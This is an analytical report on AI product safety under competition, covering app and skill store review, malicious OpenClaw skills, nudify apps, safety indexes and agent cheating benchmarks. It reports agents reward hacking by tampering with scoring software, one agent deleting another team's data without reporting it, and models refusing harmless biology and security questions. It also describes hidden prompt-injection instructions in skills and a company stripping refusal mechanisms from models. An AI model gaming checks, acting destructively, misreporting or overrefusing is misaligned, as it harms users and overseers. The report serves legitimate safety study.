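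In 2025 David Rodriguez and colleagues tested 782 custom GPTs built for romance, cybersecurity and academic work, and found signs of rule-breaking in 58.7%. They chose subjects where trouble was likely, so the rate for the whole GPT Store was probably lower. Even so, OpenAI's review was still weak a year after the store opened. The number of GPTs is a better explanation for this than pressure from rivals, since OpenAI already had the most popular chatbot.

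### Apps in ChatGPT

OpenAI tried again in October 2025 with apps that run inside a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) set out the conditions when submissions opened that December. OpenAI would review each app before listing it. Apps had to suit all audiences and request only the information they needed, and developers had to publish a privacy policy.

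*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) found that the catalogue grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 by early May 2026. It added 369 in March alone. In July, OpenAI merged the apps with add-ons for its coding agent, Codex, and went back to the name "plugins", according to Alpic's *In ChatGPT/Codex merge, OpenAI combines Apps and plugins, all based on MCP*.

By November, the documented review process was fairly thorough. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes automated checks followed by a review team. A developer whose plugin connects to an outside service must supply a video, five test cases in which the plugin should work, and three in which it should not act. After publication, OpenAI scans the connected service every day, and eligible changes go live once they pass the automated checks, so many later changes get no human review.

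OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require developers to verify their identity and forbid plugins from collecting passwords, health records or payment card data. Plugins must be suitable for users aged 13 to 17, and OpenAI won't accept adult ones until it has suitable age checks. The guidelines also prohibit services that execute crypto transfers or investment trades. Yet OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* tells users of the Coinbase plugin what to do if a trade is pending. OpenAI may have made an exception for a well-known company, which would be defensible but would mean that the published guidelines don't fully describe what it allows.

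Review still can't fix the problem Rehberger found in 2023, though stricter review would catch more dishonest developers. ChatGPT's apps share one conversation without isolation, so a malicious app can influence how ChatGPT uses a legitimate one. Phones keep apps apart, but OpenAI wanted a flight app and a calendar app to work together on the same trip. Wang and colleagues also point out that some apps compose their messages while running, so a reviewer can't know what they will send.

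OpenAI is phasing out custom GPTs, the products in its GPT Store, and helping their creators move to plugins. Its *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs in affected Enterprise workspaces.

### ClawHub opens without a review

ClawHub, OpenClaw's store, lists add-ons called skills. A skill consists of written instructions, often with some code, for teaching an agent a task. It has the same permissions as the agent, which are broad on a typical OpenClaw installation. In early February 2026, anyone with a text file and a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill, and nobody reviewed it.

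Criminals noticed quickly. OpenClaw later admitted that people trying to publish known malware targeted the store as soon as it opened.

Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and from skills.sh, another store, as of 5 February. Its scanner combined several AI models with fixed rules, and people then checked hundreds of the results. Snyk counted three kinds of problem as critical:

- hidden or deceptive instructions to the agent
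- malicious code, such as a program that steals passwords
- downloads from suspicious sources

The scanner found at least one of these in 534 skills, or 13.4%. Including skills with less serious faults, such as passwords left in the text, the total was 1,467, or 36.8%. Human reviewers confirmed that 76 skills were malicious, and eight of those were still available when Snyk published.

Snyk's headline badly overstates the danger in ClawHub's skills. It refers to 1,467 "malicious payloads", but that is the number of skills with any security flaw, and many of those flaws were honest mistakes. It also gives 36% as the share of skills with prompt injection, but the scanner found prompt injection in only 2.6% and suspicious downloads in 10.9%. Snyk sells security software, so it had a reason to make the problem sound large.

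The company also warned that a recently installed skill had a 13% chance of a critical flaw. That would be true only if people picked skills at random. The scanner found no critical flaws in the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh.

Other counts of malicious skills vary widely:

| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 1 February | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) |
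| Snyk | 5 February | 3,984 | 76 confirmed (1.9%) |
| *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit | Not stated | 2,556 | 49 likely (1.9%) |
| OpenClaw | 1 June | 67,453 | 206 (0.3%) |

Koi's figure comes from VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*, which reports that 335 of the 341 skills belonged to a single campaign. The similar results from Snyk and *ClawdPwned* make about 2% a reasonable guess for the share of skills that careful reviewers would call malicious. That is a high share for software that can read its owner's email, and one active criminal could change it within days.

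### Screening arrives afterwards

OpenClaw announced its first automatic screening on 7 February, two days after Snyk's audit. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would check every new skill, and an AI model would read the whole package to work out what it did. ClawHub would block skills judged malicious, put a warning on suspicious ones and rescan everything daily. OpenClaw called this "not a silver bullet" because a harmful instruction in ordinary English doesn't look like a virus.

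Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that ClawHub, OpenClaw's add-on store, had failed to block between February and May. Some stole data and others made money at users' expense. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them.

By June, ClawHub was checking skills before publication instead of only afterward. An AI reviewer now weighs the results of three scanners, including one from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and each skill comes with a card describing what it does and who published it. The scanners rarely agree, and all three flagged the same skill in only 468 of 67,453 cases. NVIDIA's tool flagged almost half of all skills but only 14 of the 206 that the AI reviewer judged malicious. VirusTotal, another of the scanners, flagged 150 of those 206.

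The AI reviewer also rated 25,504 skills, or 38% of the total, as suspicious. ClawHub's February policy was to leave such skills available with a warning. Users will probably stop reading the warning if it appears on more than a third of skills.

ClawHub went from no review to several layers of review in four months, while the number of skills grew enormously. Bad publicity and outside researchers seem to have caused the change, since Unit 42 says the researchers' early findings prompted the screening. Anyone can still publish on ClawHub. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes user reports, temporary holds and automatic action against repeat offenders.

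Similar checks have spread beyond ClawHub. A skills.sh listing from March carries a "Fail" from Snyk and a critical risk rating (skills.sh, 2026). NVIDIA is promoting signed and scanned skills that work in the competing coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. A shared format could improve baseline safety for all three if their users choose verified skills over the far more numerous unverified ones.

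### Copies of ChatGPT

Apple and Google had reviewed apps for over a decade before ChatGPT and already had plenty in their stores, but they still approved many ChatGPT imitators. OpenAI had no iPhone app until May 2023, so other developers sold their own, often with names and logos close to ChatGPT's. That month the security company Sophos described five such apps, some charging about $70 a year for something OpenAI offered free.

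The same thing happened after OpenAI launched its Sora video app at the end of September 2025. TechCrunch reported that more than a dozen apps using the Sora name appeared in Apple's store, and Apple removed many of them. These crude fast followers mostly cheated customers out of money, but someone who installs a fake ChatGPT also gives private conversations to an unknown company.

Apple was sometimes stricter with honest developers. In March 2023 it held up an update to BlueMail, an email app that had added ChatGPT's technology, because it worried that the AI might show children unsuitable text. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Apple asked for a 17+ rating or a content filter. Apple approved the update after the developer explained its moderation. Google took a broader step in early 2024, when it began requiring every app on Google Play that generates content with AI to let users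 report offensive results from inside the app. The rule reached more developers than any single company's promise could have.

### Nudify apps in both stores

On 27 January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, reported finding 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could make sexualised images of women without their consent. *TTP Report* (2026), published by the watchdog's parent organisation, Campaign for Accountability, says the apps appeared to break both companies' rules. Google bans apps that claim to undress people, even as a joke, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Apple has a more general ban on overtly sexual material.

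Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* reported that the apps together had more than 700 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Some were general image generators or face-swapping apps, so most of those downloads may have had nothing to do with nudity. The stores take up to 30% of such revenue, or about $35 million at most. That is trivial for either company, so I think weak checking is a more likely reason than greed that the apps got in.

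Weak checking is the more likely explanation, because many of the apps were removed quickly once outsiders had found them. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 apps, and Android Authority reported that several others were still available.

When the Tech Transparency Project looked again in April, it found that the stores' search results and advertisements directed users to such apps, 31 of which were rated suitable for minors (*Dangerous by Design*). Google replied that it investigates violations when people report them. This leaves much of the searching to volunteers, although Google could do it in minutes with the store's own search box. In May a coalition of 55 groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group in the coalition.

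### Age ratings for chatbots

Both stores base age ratings largely on a questionnaire that the developer fills in. This works tolerably for games, because developers know what their games contain. But a chatbot can produce a recipe or an erotic story, depending on what the user types and how well the filters work.

The stores' age ratings have been erratic. Megan Garcia's lawsuit alleged that Character.AI had a 12+ rating in Apple's store until mid-2024. Grok was also rated 12+ there in July 2025, when xAI added Ani, a flirtatious animated companion. Google rated DreamFace, one of the apps in the January nudify report, 13+, while Apple rated it 9+.

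Apple revised its age-rating system in July 2025, adding ratings of 13+, 16+ and 18+. It told developers to consider how often a chatbot or AI assistant might produce sensitive content, and gave them until the end of January 2026 to answer the new rating questions. This is better than ignoring chatbots, but Apple still relies on developers' own answers. A rating also does little unless a parent has set up controls on the phone.

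### Why Grok stayed

During the scandal over Grok's edits of strangers' photographs, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Grok was still available in both stores in late January, according to Storyboard18's *Apple and Google App stores still host dozens of AI nudify apps* (2026). Neither company gave a public reason at the height of the scandal, so any account of their motives is partly guesswork.

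The wording of the rules gives the stores one excuse for leaving Grok and X available. Google's ban is aimed at apps that advertise undressing, whereas Grok was a general chatbot and X a social network. Both stores also tolerate some bad content on social networks that have ways to filter and report it. But this excuse is weak, because Grok was making these pictures itself and posting them publicly. After X announced its new limits on 14 January, the stores had a better excuse, because they could treat the problem as being fixed.

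Removal would also have left Grok available on the web and to people who already had the app, while denying new users access to a large social network. Apple had a legal worry as well, because Musk's companies had sued it in August 2025, alleging that it unfairly favoured ChatGPT over Grok in its store. Removing Grok would have given them another complaint to raise in court.

Apple had removed social networks before. It took down Tumblr in 2018 after child sexual abuse images got past the site's filters, and Parler in 2021 over posts that encouraged violence. Both returned after changing their moderation. They were much smaller than X, and neither was suing Apple.

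## Comparisons across companies and other explanations

Most of the waves so far are well documented because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how a typical company behaves. Measuring many companies in the same way, including those that have had no scandal, would be a better guide.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and current harms. The institute gathered public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June. It also sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the domain scores, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

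This was the fourth edition. In the first, from December 2024, Anthropic got a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F, according to UNU, the United Nations University. The later scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the latest edition:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
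|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 |

The seven companies in all three editions averaged 1.40, then 1.64, then 1.47, a small net gain over a year. The three leaders gained about 0.15 on average, while the other four ended almost exactly where they had started.

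Some of the change in scores is probably noise. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then more than halved, although the company had no published safety framework in any of the three editions. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 between the last two editions, and the results table shows a downgrade from C+ to C, but the report's text still lists a C+. The panel also grew from six reviewers to seven over the year, and the latest edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

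xAI's fall is large enough to take seriously, but the Grok image scandal explains less of it than one might expect. xAI already had an F for current harms in December 2025, before the scandal. Its letter grade fell furthest in governance and in information sharing, and one of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's survey. xAI had answered for earlier editions but not for this one.

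Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the first edition after the company dropped its promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel still judged Anthropic's document the most detailed. This suggests that a company can weaken its commitments and still get a higher grade if it describes them well.

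The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mostly on what companies choose to disclose and can't verify their claims, so it may mistake secrecy for carelessness. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The scoring is also partly political, since one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, a cause the institute campaigns for. The institute openly wants to change the companies as well as measure them, and hopes that comparable grades will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

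Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. OpenAI and Google ranked second and third in the safety index but got no points in this one for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Developers that release their models for download scored higher on average, though Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were all in the bottom half.

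The safety index is more useful for finding practices that every company lacks. None of the nine ran a human uplift trial on its flagship model, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the AI. Almost none obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. If rivals set the baseline for one another, no company loses customers by skipping a check that all of them skip, and a hit product can't be blamed for removing that check.

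### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, which measures what models do rather than what their developers publish. One of its 17 benchmarks covers reward hacking, in which an agent makes a task look complete without doing it properly, for example by tampering with the software that scores it. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, without reporting it.

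Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives most of these results:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
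| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models available for download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated 78 times as often as the best, which suggests that developers don't share a minimum standard for honest work by agents. If they did, most models would cheat at similar rates, with perhaps one or two doing worse. Google's models alone span most of the range, so even Google doesn't seem to have a firm rule. Refusing dangerous requests looks more like a shared norm. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, people tried to break the safeguards of 24 models, and even the weakest resisted almost 89% of attempts.

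A low cheating rate doesn't mean that a model is safe in other ways. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions that makes OpenClaw risky.

The exact order near the top shouldn't carry much weight. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, and an earlier test ranked the two leading companies in the opposite order. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran older models through 475 cybersecurity tests each. Three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, compared with 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. The two tests used different tasks, so OpenAI's lower rate in December doesn't show that it improved. Asking the models about their cheating wouldn't settle the question either, since AISI found that they described it as wrong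 less than half the time.

Gray Swan also has a conflict of interest. It pays for the public tests itself under a written policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee on OpenAI's board. OpenAI's models took the top four places in the cheating test. Nothing suggests the results are wrong, and Google's success on prompt injection is evidence against simple favouritism. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes the ranking harder for others to check.

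The table can't show whether the industry's standard for agents is rising, much less how a hit product affected it. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but these are a few pairs of models of different sizes, all from one set of results.

### What users reward

Users often react badly to stricter models, as they did to Meta's dull BlenderBot and OpenAI's less flattering GPT-5. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that some customers complained when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, refused harmless questions about biology and cybersecurity. The US Commerce Department nonetheless considered the model too dangerous and ordered its suspension on national security grounds within days of its release.

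At least one company sells AI with most safeguards removed. Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, advertises AI that "doesn't say no". It takes a model that anyone may download, most recently Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and removes the internal mechanisms that produce refusals. The company says this leaves the model's reasoning and coding skills unchanged. It still keeps minimal safeguards, blocking text about child sexual abuse and self-harm.

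Neither the complaints nor Abliteration's existence shows how many customers a company loses by being strict. People satisfied with a filter rarely post about it, and a start-up can survive on a tiny share of the market. OpenAI's Astra was in heavy demand in September, even though the company had just strengthened the model's safeguards. Better evidence would come from comparing cancellations before and after a company tightened a filter, ideally for only some users. Companies run such trials constantly but almost never publish them.

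If customers care more about safeguards that protect them than about those that protect strangers, we would expect them to push companies to loosen refusals but reduce cheating. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete hard for programmers, had the seven lowest cheating rates. This supports the argument only weakly, because xAI also wants programmers and none of its models were among the seven.

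### Other reasons for looser rules

Many specialists believe that competition makes AI more dangerous. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. Competitive dynamics tied for the most severe, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the ratings were opinions about the future, and the definition of competitive dynamics included races between states. Even if the experts are right, a company that loosened its safety rules after a rival's hit product may have done so for another reason.

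Politics is one possible explanation, and is probably part of why OpenAI relaxed its image rules in March 2025. Military work is a clearer example. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. A popular app could not plausibly have caused this, since the customer was the government. Researchers can separate the effect of politics from that of a hit product by comparing companies in different countries. If a hit spreads everywhere but only American companies loosen their rules, politics is the better explanation. It is also the better explanation if they loosen rules on products that the hit doesn't compete with.

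Better models can also justify fewer refusals. An early filter might block every question that contains the word "bomb", while a newer model can tell a history student from someone buying chemicals. Researchers can check for this by counting both the harmless requests a model refuses and the harmful ones it answers. Suppose a chatbot refuses 20 of 100 harmless requests and 90 of 100 harmful ones. If its successor refuses 5 and 92, the model has become better at telling them apart, but if it refuses 5 and 70, the company has loosened the rules.

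Companies can't assume that more capable models will automatically bring this improvement. According to The Decoder, the UK institute concluded that cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, "and not just raw capability". A company that wants fewer harmful answers has to work on reducing them, and it may have less time to do so during a rush.

Competition over capability is harder to separate from the effect of a hit, because a popular product often contains an impressive model. DeepSeek's R1, for example, was both a technical shock and the top app. ChatGPT and OpenClaw are better tests. ChatGPT ran on an older model than the one OpenAI was about to release, and OpenClaw had no model of its own, so a rival that hurried after either was responding mainly to its popularity. The opposite test would be a model that leads the technical rankings but attracts few consumers.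 If rivals shorten their testing just as much after its release, they are racing over capability and would have done so without a hit.

Finally, safeguards may only seem to be getting worse because the news covers failures but not quiet improvements. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, mostly from programmers' forums. An AI model sorted the complaints, rating 121 as severe and 1,468 as negligible. The collection is useful for learning what goes wrong, but nobody files a report when an agent behaves well. If complaints doubled while the number of users tripled, complaints per user would have fallen by a third.

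Researchers can tell heavier reporting from worse behaviour by running the same test on every release, including those that never made the news. If complaints rise while the failure rate stays flat, the cause is more people using the products or more people complaining, not worse products.

### A study that could settle it

The 2026 experiment with 338 players had no comparison group without a rival, but a study of real companies could include one. It would compare companies whose customers might leave for the hit product with companies that build similar models for buyers the hit doesn't attract, such as hospitals or factories. Both groups face roughly the same politics and technical progress, but only the first has to respond to the hit product.

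In this invented example, the researchers record how many days outside experts spend testing each new model:

| | Exposed companies | Unexposed companies | Difference in the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before the hit | 40 days | 38 days | |
| Six months after | 22 days | 30 days | |
| Change since before | −18 | −8 | −10 |
| Two years after | 34 days | 36 days | |
| Change since before | −6 | −2 | −4 |

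Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The exposed companies cut 18 days, but the unexposed ones cut 8 even though they didn't have to respond to the hit, perhaps because software had taken over some of the work. A researcher would therefore attribute 10 days to the hit, while someone who looked only at the exposed companies would have attributed all 18. Two years later, 4 of those 10 days are still missing, so most of the weakening was temporary, but the rest has lasted so far.

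The calculation works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the hit. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups changed similarly over several releases before the hit. They also have to choose the hits without looking at what happened to safety. They could use a fixed rule, such as including every consumer AI product that gains 10 million users within two months. That would include hits that caused no scandal, which the earlier cases mostly leave out.

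The hit may also affect companies in the unexposed group, because AI developers hire one another's staff and read one another's safety documents. If 3 of the 8 days that the unexposed group cut were a response to the hit, the hit's true effect on the exposed group was 13 days, and the study would underestimate it. Researchers could partly check this by comparing products within one company, such as a consumer chatbot and a tool for hospitals, though the same safety team might work on both.

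The small number of companies is a bigger problem. With eight companies, there are only 70 ways to choose which four are exposed. So even if the exposed four made the four deepest cuts, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1 in 70. With three in each group, it would be 1 in 20. Combining several waves would help, but less than it seems to, because the same few companies appear in most of them.

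Such a study also needs records from before the hit, and companies rarely publish how long they tested a model. The outside assessors now inside OpenAI and Anthropic could keep those records, if their agreements allow it. Public test results are easier to obtain. Gray Swan plans to run each new release through its benchmarks, which would provide a baseline for the next hit if the tests stay comparable. For ChatGPT, researchers would have to reconstruct the baseline from old documents and whatever the companies would share.
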